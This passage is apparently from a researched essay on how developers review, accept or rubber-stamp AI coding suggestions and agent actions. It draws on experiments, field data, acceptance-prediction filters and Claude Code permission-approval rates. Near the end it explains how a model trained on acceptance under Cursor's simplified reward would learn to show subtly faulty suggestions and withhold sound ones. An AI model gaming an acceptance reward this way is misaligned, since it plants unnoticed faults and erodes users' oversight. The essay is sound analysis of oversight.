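| Humans and AI | 34.29% | 21.86% |
| Humans only | 8.08% | 25.21% |

Humans took part in about 42% of the reviews of agent-written pull requests, and only about 30% of all such pull requests had any recorded human review. About a quarter of the human comments on agent-written pull requests were commands to an agent rather than independent checking, compared with under 2% on human-written ones.

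Whether code gets reviewed may depend more on who submits it than on whether AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines more than 2,000 open-source repositories from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for those with traces of AI was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that it came largely from a few prolific people whose pull requests received little review.

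The review rate was lowest, at times below 30%, for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. But their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written pull requests, so AI cannot fully explain why it is low.

### When output grows faster than review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows one company through what the paper's subtitle calls an "Enterprise 2x Mandate". AI-written pull requests grew to about 90% of the total. The number of pull requests reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of developers reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

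These percentages don't show how many pull requests humans reviewed. Suppose the company had 100 pull requests in an early period and 310 in a later one. If the shares apply to those same periods, humans reviewed 89 at first and about 211 later, and each reviewer covered roughly 1.6 times as many. Even so, the number without a human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

Human reviews of AI-written code at this company were not obviously more superficial than reviews of other code. After the mandate, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review, controlling for author, month and size. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a similar result from Zhong and colleagues, who analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than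 human-written code.

Extra comments and rounds of review can mean that reviewers took more care, or that the code had more faults to fix. Either explanation is compatible with the fall in human review at the company, because AI-written code can take more effort to review while a growing amount of it reaches the project with no human review.

### Skipped review and postponed review

Developers' own accounts of their habits are also mixed. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 people who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of these, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, and 56% said they inspected the added and removed lines. But 50% agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not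 keep up.

Such answers are hard to convert into a measure of behaviour because the respondents volunteered, and "carefully" can mean a minute to one developer and an hour to another. People can also believe they have been more thorough when their eye movements suggest otherwise, as Khojah's reviewers did. Many of the same respondents often approved an agent's actions without a close look, so careful review of code does not reliably extend to those actions.

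A developer who does not read a change may still expect something or someone else to check it. In the survey, 38% said they relied on automated tests, 21% on another developer and 12% on another AI tool. Relying on these checks can be a deliberate choice. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that people may set limits for an agent in advance, follow its work as it happens or review the result afterwards. How closely they look depends on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task and the time they have.

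A review can fairly be called postponed if a person or tool will later check the code, could find the fault, and will do so before the fault causes harm. Otherwise the developer has skipped the review, whatever they intended. With the clean-up script, the developer might accept the filter unread because a colleague will review it, while the colleague approves the pull request because they assume the developer read the filter, so nobody checks it.

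How much AI-written code is merged unread depends on whether authors and reviewers read the same changes. Suppose authors read 60% of their AI-written changes and colleagues read 70%. If the colleagues choose independently of the authors, nobody reads 12% of the changes. That share can fall to zero if colleagues concentrate on what the authors left unread, or reach 30% if both groups read the conspicuous changes and skip the routine-looking ones. Researchers therefore cannot work out how much code nobody has read from separate figures for authors and reviewers. They would have to follow individual changes from the first suggestion to the merge and record who read each one.

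## How often do faulty or insecure suggestions get through?

The experiments on this question differ too much to yield a single rate, but faults often got through in all of them. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest to a direct count, with student programmers accepting about 23% of the suggestions containing one particular memory bug. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), professional developers who started from an AI-written review typically found half of the faults the researchers had planted, no more than developers without that help. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old.

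### What an experiment has to establish

An experiment can show that people let a fault through because a tool proposed it if it has a proposal with a known error, a control group that works without the tool, and a record of what each person accepted. Suppose researchers give 100 developers the clean-up script whose filter tests the wrong date, and 30 leave the filter in. Another 100 write the script without an assistant, and 20 make the same mistake. The assistant then accounts for about 10 of the 30 errors. The record matters because a developer can reject the faulty filter and then type the same mistake.

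Even an experiment with all of this may fail to distinguish automation bias from ignorance. A student who has never heard of a particular security flaw will accept code that contains it, whether the code comes from an assistant, a textbook or a friend. As in the flight experiment, bias is the better explanation only if contradicting information was easily available.

### Two experiments with students

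In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), 47 people, about 85% of them students, had up to two hours for a set of short security-related tasks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work with or without an assistant built on OpenAI's codex-davinci-002, and 33 people with it and 14 without it completed the study. Both groups could search the web. Those with the assistant typed requests into a separate panel and copied what they wanted into their own code.

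| Task | Language | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | Python | 7 of 33 (21%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Sign a message | Python | 1 of 33 (3%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Open files from one folder only | Python | 4 of 33 (12%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Add a record to a database | JavaScript | 12 of 33 (36%) | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Turn a number into text | C | 7 of 33 (21%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |

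The assisted group did worse on every task except the one in C, where Perry and colleagues call the results inconclusive. On the database task, for example, 12 of the 33 people with the assistant wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with one of the 14 without it. SQL injection lets an attacker run commands on a database by entering them in an input such as a name.

The abstract says the assisted group wrote "significantly less secure code", which is somewhat stronger than the statistics support. Simple comparisons on individual tasks did find significant differences. But in a regression across all tasks that controlled for security training, student status and programming experience, the difference was just short of significant (p = 0.056, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The estimated odds of a secure answer were about 47% lower with the assistant, with a 95% confidence interval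 from 72% lower to 2% higher. When the same regression was run on each task separately, the assistant had no significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons.

On every task, people with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control group did. Among those whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. People who wrote secure code tended to trust the assistant less. On the folder task, their average trust rating was 1.5, compared with 4.0 for those whose answers were insecure. Distrust may have led them to check more, or they may have known enough about security both to distrust the assistant and to write secure code.

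Many participants did check their code, but not for security flaws. One received code for signing messages that lacked an import statement, worked out the problem from the error messages, wrote tests and submitted the code when it passed, although it was still insecure. Another asked for a function that would open a file only if it was in a folder called "/safedir". The assistant's code checked whether the file's path began with that name, and the participant accepted it. But the check was easy to get around, because a path can begin with "/safedir" and then use two dots to leave the folder.

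These cases look more like missing knowledge than automation bias. The signing task offers better evidence of bias, because the assistant often chose software libraries that were insecure, and users could have learned this from the warnings in the libraries' documentation. Perry and colleagues suspect that people with the assistant were less inclined to search for such information.

On the experiment's database task, participants without security experience copied 25.3% of the assistant's outputs, and those with such experience copied 6.7%. These rates cover secure and insecure outputs together. The experiment does not give a false acceptance rate, because the researchers planted no errors.

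Sandoval and colleagues found a much smaller effect on security. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 C functions for a shopping list. Half the students saw inline suggestions from code-cushman-001, a less capable OpenAI model than the one Perry used. Three of the researchers read the code without knowing which group had written it and recorded its security weaknesses.

The assisted students' code had fewer severe weaknesses per line (22% fewer in functions that passed the tests) but slightly more per function (2.24 compared with 2.14). They also wrote more functions that compiled, 204 compared with the control group's 139. Those functions contained 451 severe weaknesses in the assisted group and 290 in the control group. A project that accepted all the code would therefore have received 47% more functions from the assisted students, and 56% more severe weaknesses.

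Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the assisted group's rate of severe bugs was "no greater than 10%" above the control group's. The 10% is a tolerance they chose for their statistical test, not an increase they measured. They could rule out a larger increase in severe weaknesses per line for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but not quite for functions that passed the tests (p = 0.06). *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) misreports this as a finding that assistants cause 10% more security bugs.

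### Counting one bug from suggestion to final file

Sandoval's team did not plant errors either, but the model repeatedly introduced one. To store an item's name in the shopping list, it often suggested code that kept only a reference to the text instead of copying it. If another part of the program later released that memory, the shopping list code would still try to use it.

The researchers list 24 assisted students whose final code contained this bug. Together, these students saw 230 suggestions with the bug and accepted 53, a false acceptance rate of 23%. One student saw 69 of those suggestions and accepted five. Without that student, the rate is 30%.

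The acceptance rate is far higher per person than per suggestion. Of the 22 listed students who saw a suggestion containing the bug, 20 accepted at least one. This overstates the risk for students in general, because the list leaves out everyone whose final code was free of the bug. But the risk does grow with each faulty suggestion a person sees. Someone who accepts 23% of faulty suggestions has a 73% chance of accepting at least one out of five, if the decisions are independent.

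The records also show that bugs in the final file did not always come from the assistant. In seven of the 24 cases, the bug appeared in the student's own code before it appeared in any suggestion. Across all types, Sandoval and colleagues traced 36% of the weaknesses to accepted suggestions, with or without later edits, and 63% to code that the students typed themselves. The students had typed about 60% of the code, so accepted code was roughly as faulty as their own.

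There is also little sign that the students filtered out bad suggestions. The researchers had the same model write complete solutions, with a program accepting whatever compiled. Five such solutions averaged 2.02 severe weaknesses per compiling function, compared with 2.21 for the assisted students and 2.09 for the control group. The assisted students did no better than automatic acceptance, though five solutions are too few for a firm comparison.

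### Why the two experiments disagree

Task and language explain much of the difference. Perry's only task in C also showed no clear harm, and the larger gaps were in Python and JavaScript. Those tasks often required knowledge that people couldn't get from seeing their code work, such as which encryption library is safe. The shopping list required careful memory handling, which the students often got wrong without help, so an assistant that made those mistakes at nearly the same rate could add little harm.

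The measures differ too. Perry counted how many people gave a secure answer, while Sandoval's main results are weaknesses per line. The assisted students in Sandoval's study wrote longer programs, averaging 281 lines compared with 248, which lowers their rate per line even if the number of weaknesses stays the same. Sandoval's students also had two weeks and a set of tests, whereas Perry's participants had two hours for everything.

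Differences in skill cannot explain much of the disagreement between the two experiments, since most participants in both were students. Skill may still matter within a group, since Perry's participants with security experience had lower copying rates. Neither experiment shows how experienced developers would have done, because so few professionals took part.

A weaker model doesn't explain the difference either, because Perry used the stronger model and found the larger harm. Models have improved over time, though. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure suggestions fell from 36.54% to 27.25%. How much this helps depends on how many of the insecure suggestions users accept. If they accept 30% in both periods, the number that get through falls from about 11 to about 8 per 100 suggestions. If the improvement makes them less careful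 and they accept 40%, the number returns to about 11.

### Evidence from newer assistants

*From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 professional software engineers recruited between November 2025 and January 2026. Researchers interviewed the engineers about security, then watched them think aloud as they completed security-relevant tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. No one in the coding sessions mentioned a security requirement in their first prompt, including people who had just explained the relevant vulnerability in the interview. The interview should have made them think about security more than usual, so they might mention it even less in their ordinary work.

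Bappy and colleagues interpret this as a move from preventing security problems while writing code to looking for them during review. At that stage, engineers have to weigh security against time pressure. The engineers applied similar trust to routine code and security-critical code, and those who had learned to program before AI assistants were available did not reliably do better than those who had always used them. Some engineers had developed their own precautions, such as using prompt templates with security instructions or asking the AI about remaining security concerns once the code worked.

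The study is better evidence of when developers think of security than of how many faults they miss. Leaving a requirement out of the first prompt is different from accepting a faulty answer, because a developer can still add the requirement or fix the code later. The study also had no control group, so it cannot show that the same engineers would have thought of security earlier if they had written the code by hand.

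Bappy and colleagues also describe an experiment that did use known errors, in which Serafini and colleagues altered ChatGPT's responses to include insecure code. One example was MD5, a method of scrambling passwords that is no longer safe. Developers often trusted the insecure code without checking it properly. Security prompts and guidelines reduced its use, but Bappy and colleagues give no rates.

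In *Insecure by design?*, a briefing paper in *Computers & Security*, Glas, Nirschl and colleagues (2026) warn that developers trust AI-generated code too much. They review earlier research and offer recommendations, but report no new experiment. Their discussion of overconfidence relies partly on Perry's study of 47 people, so the two papers are not independent evidence on that point.

### When an AI has already reviewed the code

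The experiments described so far all concern commission errors. Tufano and colleagues tested for omission errors by checking whether people miss faults that an AI reviewer has overlooked. Their experiment involved 29 professional developers and six small programs, each written in both Java and Python. The researchers planted 48 issues in the code, from poor documentation to logic errors.

The developers produced 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first, they worked without help. In the second, they started with a review by GPT-4 and could keep, change or delete its comments. In the third, they started with a review that the researchers had written to identify every planted issue but presented as automatic. The researchers had a record of what the developers kept.

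GPT-4's reviews identified an average of 42% of the planted issues. Developers who started from these reviews ended with a median of 50%, the same as those who worked alone. One fault GPT-4 missed was in a hexadecimal conversion function that used base 8 instead of base 16.

GPT-4's help did not raise the share of faults that developers found above 50%. If a developer finds 50% of the faults and GPT-4 independently finds 42%, together they should find 71%, because both would miss only 29% (0.50 × 0.58). The actual result is what we would expect if GPT-4 found only faults that the developers would have found anyway. Some overlap is likely, because some faults are easy for both to find, but Tufano and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement partly to the way GPT-4's comments steered the developers' attention.

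The places where developers commented support this explanation. Across all the reviews, those working alone commented on 484 different lines, while those who started from GPT-4's reviews commented on 371, mostly close to what it had pointed out. They still edited its reviews, keeping about seven of its nine comments on average and adding nearly five issues of their own, but hardly any of the issues they added were planted ones. Two outside developers rated GPT-4's additional issues as less severe, on average, than the planted ones.

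The developers were just as willing to follow the review that identified everything. They kept nearly all of its comments and usually finished with all of the planted issues. Their final reviews were therefore complete or half-complete depending on what the tool had found. Neither kind of AI review saved time. Reviews took an average of 42 minutes without help and 56 or 57 minutes with it, although the difference was not statistically significant.

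Tufano and colleagues warn that their sample may be too small. In their regression, GPT-4's review had almost no estimated effect on the odds of finding a planted issue, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the odds to twice the odds, so a considerable benefit or harm is still possible. The programs were also short, at 75 to 528 lines, and GPT-4 received only a one-sentence request for a detailed review. Current models would probably find more of the faults, leaving fewer for a human to miss, but the human would not necessarily search any harder.

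The researchers recommend that people review the code themselves before they see the AI's comments. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar in which developers generally preferred to have the AI's review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference does not show which order catches more faults.

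### Faults in real projects

Outside the laboratory, researchers can count faults in finished code but usually cannot tell whether anyone looked for them. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 200 "vibe-coded" applications, which people build by describing what they want and often accept with little inspection. More than 90% had at least one vulnerability. Because a single flaw is enough for an application to be counted, this figure can be high even when most parts of each application are sound. If an application has 100 parts, each with an independent 2.3% chance of being vulnerable, the chance of at least one vulnerability is 90%.

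*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) analysed a much larger set of field data: 302,579 commits from 6,299 public GitHub repositories, all with a visible trace of one of five AI coding tools. The researchers checked the files before and after each commit using static analysis, which searches code for known problem patterns without running it. They attributed a new problem to a commit only if it was on a line that the commit had changed.

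About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue, for a total of 484,366 issues. Most of these (89.3%) were code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but may never cause a failure. Another 6.0% were correctness issues and 4.7% were security issues. The commits also fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but they introduced about one and a half times as many security issues as they fixed.

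Liu and colleagues then looked for the introduced issues in the latest version of each repository. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 105,364 (22.7%) were still there. The share was 22.8% for issues more than nine months old and 21.3% for those less than three months old. This suggests that developers either remove an issue fairly soon or leave it for a long time, although the older and newer commits may come from different kinds of projects.

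These figures do not show that anyone failed to review the code. A reviewer may have noticed an unused variable and decided that it was not worth another round of changes. Two of the researchers also checked a sample of 99 issues by hand and found that about 14% were false alarms. The study does not compare these commits with human-written ones, because developers can use AI without leaving a trace, so it cannot show whether people would have left fewer problems. As with merged code in general, an issue can also disappear without anyone noticing it, for example when someone rewrites the whole file for an unrelated reason.

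Individual cases can be more informative than the survival rate. In the project Firecrawl, the coding agent Devin added a line that used a variable called "cache", which did not exist in that function. Running the line would have caused an error, so probably no one had run it before accepting the change. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later. The study therefore counts it as an issue that did not survive, although it is much better evidence of a missed check than an unused variable that is still in the code.

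## What makes a developer more or less likely to accept a suggestion?

Developers who have recently accepted many suggestions are likely to accept the next one too. Acceptance also varies with the task, the programming language and how often the tool interrupts. Most of the evidence is correlational and concerns acceptance in general. Much less is known about what makes people accept wrong suggestions, which matters more for automation bias.

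### The developer

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed 66,329 inline suggestions (66,239 elsewhere in the paper) from an assistant at a large technology company. The suggestions went to 113 developers on 12 projects over six months. The researchers compared accepted and rejected suggestions on more than 50 measures, and counted a difference only if it was statistically significant and above a minimum size.

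Past behaviour stood out as a predictor of acceptance. Developers tended to accept suggestions more often if they had accepted more of them, and a larger share, in the previous seven days. Acceptance also tended to be higher in projects where it had recently been high. Al Awad and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much smaller study, where a developer's recent acceptance ratio was the best predictor of their next decision.

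This could be because some people have stopped reading suggestions and accept them out of habit, or because the tool suits some people's work, so they are right to accept more. Neither study measured whether the accepted code was correct, so their results fit either explanation.

Skill is more clearly linked to whether developers accept wrong suggestions, although the evidence is observational. In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) observed 21 novice programmers using generative AI and tracked their eye movements. Twenty completed the problem, some quickly and others with difficulty, so their finished programs would not have revealed who had struggled. The quick students used AI to produce code they already intended to write and ignored incorrect or unhelpful suggestions. The struggling students often thought they had done better than they had.

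Knowing about a particular kind of fault may do more than years on the job to keep developers from accepting faulty suggestions. In Perry's study, participants with security experience copied far fewer of the assistant's outputs, but the professional engineers in Bappy's study trusted routine and security-critical code about equally.

Surveys show which developers are open to AI. In *AI Where It Matters* (2025), junior developers were more receptive to AI support, as were those with more AI experience or a higher tolerance for risk. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a survey of 448 developers, also links AI experience and risk tolerance to a willingness to let AI act with less oversight. Developers gave up less control over tasks they identified with. These answers do not predict how many faults people accept, because someone can want an assistant's help and still check its code carefully.

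Confidence in the tool may reduce checking. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. Workers reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI, and more when they were more confident in their own ability. These are correlations between self-reports from many occupations, not only software development. People may also think less critically about AI output on easy tasks, where confidence in it is justified.

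Wu and colleagues observed extreme cases of such confidence among people programming with AI. One participant said that ChatGPT was always right and that a wrong output must mean a bad prompt. Another spent three minutes checking their laptop for a fault before suspecting the AI's code.

But people also accept suggestions from tools they do not consider reliable. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) reports a five-day field study of an assistant that offers suggestions without being asked. Only 27% of participants rated its chat suggestions as reliable, but 47% felt comfortable accepting them, so at least a fifth were comfortable accepting suggestions they had not rated as reliable.

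For *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched seven students and seven professionals work on their own or open-source projects for an hour each, and labelled every action that seemed to reflect a cognitive bias. They found a bias in 456 of the 808 actions that involved a language model (56.4%), compared with 527 of the other 1,205 (43.7%). The abstract mistakenly gives 56.4% as the share of biased actions that involved a language model; the correct figure is 46.4%.

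Automation bias belongs to a category the researchers call "suggester preference", which they found in 102 actions by ten of the 14 developers. One developer, who did not want to deal with HTML, asked ChatGPT for a complete solution and pasted it in without reviewing it. When it failed, he did the same with another assistant until a version ran without errors after seven minutes. "Instant gratification", choosing a quick result despite later drawbacks, was more common, with 156 actions.

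The 808 actions include writing prompts and reading answers, so these counts are not acceptance rates. The labels also depend on the researchers' judgement of what people were thinking, and are a poor guide to which actions went wrong. Developers later undid or redid 29.8% of the biased actions involving a language model and about 29% of the unbiased ones. For actions showing suggester preference, the figure was only 21.5%. Perhaps following the tool usually worked, or developers didn't notice the faults within the hour.

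### The task

Wu and colleagues found that developers were more likely to accept suggestions when a task felt either highly familiar or highly unfamiliar. They were more sceptical about tasks they knew but could not do fluently, such as connecting to a database. One participant searched Google to check a link from ChatGPT, although the link was correct. The finding relies on interviews and participants' labels of their own recordings rather than a count of accepted suggestions, so it is more of a hypothesis than a measured effect.

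Even if acceptance is equally high at both extremes, the risk of accepting a faulty suggestion may differ. Suppose an assistant suggests the faulty filter for deleting inactive accounts. A developer who built the shop's account system may see at once that it tests the wrong date. A newcomer may not know that a separate login date exists, and sees only a plausible field name. The expert can quickly recognise and accept sound suggestions, while the newcomer accepts sound and faulty ones alike. Wu's study did not test this, because it did not compare how often people accepted right and wrong suggestions.

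Developers may readily accept suggestions on familiar work without saving time. In METR's trial with experienced open-source developers, Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence that AI slowed people down more on tasks they had a lot of experience with. The developers also said AI was more helpful on unfamiliar tasks.

Acceptance also varies by programming language. In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues found that developers accepted GitHub Copilot's suggestions more often in JavaScript and Python than in TypeScript, the language in which Copilot made the most suggestions. They suggest that AI has a relative advantage in JavaScript and Python because programmers in those languages don't normally declare whether a variable holds, say, a number or text. Conventional tools use such declarations to work out what code could come next. The comparison is correlational, and people who write Python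 may also do different kinds of work from people who write TypeScript. The acceptance rates don't show in which language developers accepted more faulty suggestions.

In the same data, Copilot users in the United States accepted 23.5% of suggestions at weekends, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 21.2% during working hours. These differences were mainly between people, because the time made very little difference once Ziegler and colleagues took each person's usual hours into account. People who mostly worked on weekdays accepted fewer suggestions in general, and people accepted slightly fewer when they worked outside their usual hours. Jiang and colleagues found no meaningful difference by time of day or between workdays and other days.

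In Jiang's data, developers accepted suggestions more often in projects where files had less code before the point of the suggestion. The researchers think developers may want more help when starting a new file or feature. However, this measure is a weekly average for each project. The amount of code before an individual suggestion made no meaningful difference to acceptance, so the result may reflect something else about those projects. The data cover only 12 projects, so a few unusual ones could have a large influence.

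### The suggestion

Jiang and colleagues found no meaningful difference between accepted and rejected suggestions in their length, the time the tool took to generate them or their similarity to the preceding code.

Developers whose suggestions over the previous week were longer and slower to generate on average accepted more of them, but an individual suggestion was no more likely to be accepted because it was long or slow. A company that made its suggestions longer might therefore see no benefit. The paper's discussion relies on the weekly averages when it states that accepted suggestions were longer and took more time to generate, and concludes that developers value quality over speed.

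Jiang and colleagues believe the most important factor is whether a suggestion matches the developer's intention, which the logs do not record. That seems likely, but a suggestion can match the developer's intention and still be wrong. If a developer wrongly believes the account-opening date is the right one to test, the faulty filter matches their intention.

Zhou and colleagues saw prior beliefs lead developers both to accept and to reject suggestions. One developer accepted the charting library ChatGPT suggested because he already had it in mind. Another received a bad answer while debugging and later dismissed a correct one because it seemed to repeat the first. A log would record that mistaken rejection in the same way as a sensible one.

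The best experimental evidence on wrong suggestions comes from outside programming, in the annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite. If effort affects developers as it affected people in that experiment, they may accept a fault that takes an hour to fix more often than one that takes a minute, even if they can spot both equally well.

### How tools predict and increase acceptance

The timing of suggestions can affect whether developers accept them. Jiang and colleagues found that acceptance tended to be higher among developers whose tools had left longer gaps between suggestions, and several developers had complained that frequent suggestions broke their concentration. Al Awad and colleagues found that acceptance was lower when people typed quickly without pausing or often used built-in help and automatic fixes, and often higher when they typed more slowly with more interruptions.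 These findings are also correlations, and pauses may be more common in tasks where help is useful.

Jiang and colleagues used their results to build CSAP (Code Suggestion Acceptance Prediction), a small neural network that predicts whether a developer will accept a suggestion before the tool displays it. It uses 12 measures, including past acceptance by the developer and within the project, the average gap between suggestions, and the editor's version. They trained it on the earliest 80% of the data and tested it on the remaining 13,248 suggestions.

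CSAP predicted 97.3% of the decisions correctly. The reported error rates imply that developers accepted only about one in ten of the test suggestions, so always predicting "reject" would have been right about 90% of the time. The company's existing filter (57.4%) and a large language model given the same measures as CSAP (86.4%) both did worse than that. CSAP's results on the rare acceptances are more informative. It identified 86.4% of them, and when it predicted an acceptance, it was right 85.8% of the time.

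The editor version contributed most to CSAP's accuracy, which fell to 89.9% without it and by 6.5 percentage points without the developer's past acceptance ratio. Developers accepted more suggestions in older versions of the editor. The company says newer editors generally came with newer models, and suspects that the models' training data had fallen behind changes in software libraries.

The 12 measures CSAP uses describe the person, the project and the editor, but not the suggestion itself. CSAP could use them to identify situations in which developers accepted about 86% of suggestions, compared with about 10% overall. Habitual acceptance could produce this pattern, but so could routine work for which the tool is well suited.

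If the company hid every suggestion that CSAP predicts developers will reject, the acceptance rate in the test data would rise from about 10% to 86%. Developers would no longer see about one in seven of the suggestions they would have accepted, but would make the same decisions about the rest. This estimate is calculated from past logs, not measured in a live trial.

Al Awad's filter, which did run live, was more cautious, withholding a suggestion only if the estimated chance of acceptance was 10% or less. On held-out data, it blocked 41.6% of the suggestions that developers had rejected and 3.5% of those they had accepted. GitHub Copilot also had a filter in 2022, according to an analysis by Parth Thakkar. Jain and two colleagues at Cursor report in a company post, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), that Copilot's filter combined 11 factors into a score, including the programming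 language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%.

The code editor Cursor builds this choice into the model that writes the suggestions. The model, called Tab, learns by reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model's actions more likely if they earn a reward and less likely if they incur a penalty. In the post's simplified example, Tab receives 0.75 points if the user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 if the user rejects it, and gets nothing for staying silent. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

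0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, showing a suggestion raises the model's expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the possibility of further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Training requires reactions to the current model, so Cursor releases an updated version to users, collects their decisions and trains on them again. Each round of release and collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

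Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate than the previous one. These figures imply almost no change in the number of accepted suggestions. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 250, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 253. The main benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions, each of which can interrupt the developer. The post gives no figures on whether the accepted code was correct.

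### Why a higher rate need not mean better judgement

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 500 are sound, 400 are obviously wrong and 100 are subtly wrong. The developer accepts 200 of the sound suggestions, none of the obviously wrong ones and 50 of the subtly wrong ones. The company then adds a filter that hides the obviously wrong suggestions.

| | No filter | Filter, same checking | Filter, less checking |
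|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Acceptance rate | 25% | 41.7% | 45% |
| False acceptance rate | 10% | 50% | 70% |
| Share of accepted code that is wrong | 20% | 20% | 25.9% |

With the filter, the acceptance rate rises from 25% to 41.7%, although the developer makes the same decisions and accepts the same 50 faults. The false acceptance rate rises from 10% to 50% because the filter has removed the wrong suggestions that were easiest to reject. Neither increase reflects a change in the developer's judgement.

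The last column shows what could happen if the developer starts to check less. The filter raised the share of sound suggestions from half to five in six, and Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency suggests that people may pay less attention when a tool is more reliable. If the developer accepts 70 of the subtly wrong suggestions, more faults enter the code and the acceptance rate rises again. Developers might instead check more carefully, since fewer interruptions may leave them more attention for each suggestion. None of these studies of filters or training measured which effect is stronger.

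Training on acceptance creates a similar problem. Under Cursor's simplified reward, a suggestion with a hidden fault and a 60% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.35, compared with −0.05 for a sound suggestion in an unfamiliar style with a 20% chance. The model would learn to show the faulty suggestion and withhold the sound one. Acceptance is still a useful signal when developers reject most faulty suggestions, but it does not train the model to avoid the faults they miss.

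A company can even raise the acceptance rate by splitting the same code into more suggestions. Ziegler and colleagues warn that cutting each suggestion in half and offering the halves one after the other would probably double the number of acceptances without adding many rejections. For example, a developer who accepts three of ten suggestions has an acceptance rate of 30%. If the tool splits all ten, the three acceptances become six, but there are still seven rejections because the developer never sees the second halves of the rejected suggestions. The rate rises to six out of 13, or 46%, for the same code.

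GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a related problem. GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also optimises for other measures, including how many accepted characters remain in the code, and reports that this number is 20% higher with its new model. Like any retention measure, this discourages suggestions that people accept and soon delete, but not suggestions with faults that nobody notices.

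## How often do people approve a coding agent's actions without reading them?

Permission logs record a click but not whether anyone read the request first, so the evidence is indirect. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve about 97% of its permission prompts. In one survey, a fifth of practitioners said they approve requests by default. In another, nearly two thirds of developers said they often approve at least one type of action without looking closely. Many other actions run without a prompt because the user has turned prompts off.

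### What a 97% approval rate shows

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Neither post explains how Anthropic counted the prompts. Both posts also promote auto mode, in which an automated reviewer takes over most approvals, so Anthropic had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, but it remained optional for Enterprise customers.

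Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but considers an approval rate this high a sign that many users click through "reflexively". A test it commissioned with 1,053 paid testers also suggests this. The approval rate alone is weaker evidence than the test, because an attentive user with a well-behaved agent would also approve nearly everything.

As with code suggestions, how much we can learn from the approval rate depends on what share of requests are harmful. If 10% were harmful and users approved 97% of all requests, they must have approved at least 70% of the harmful ones. If 5% were harmful, the minimum is 40%. But if 3% or fewer were harmful, users could have rejected all of the harmful requests or none of them.

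A harmful share below 3% is plausible. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic had its own model classify almost a million actions by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. This is a rough guide at best, because reversibility doesn't determine whether an action is harmful, and about half of the actions came from outside software engineering.

Between March and August, the share of approval prompts that users rejected fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, newer models may have proposed fewer bad actions, or the mix of users may have changed. The fall is a little surprising because many users had set up rules to approve routine commands automatically, which should have left a larger share of unusual requests among the remaining prompts.

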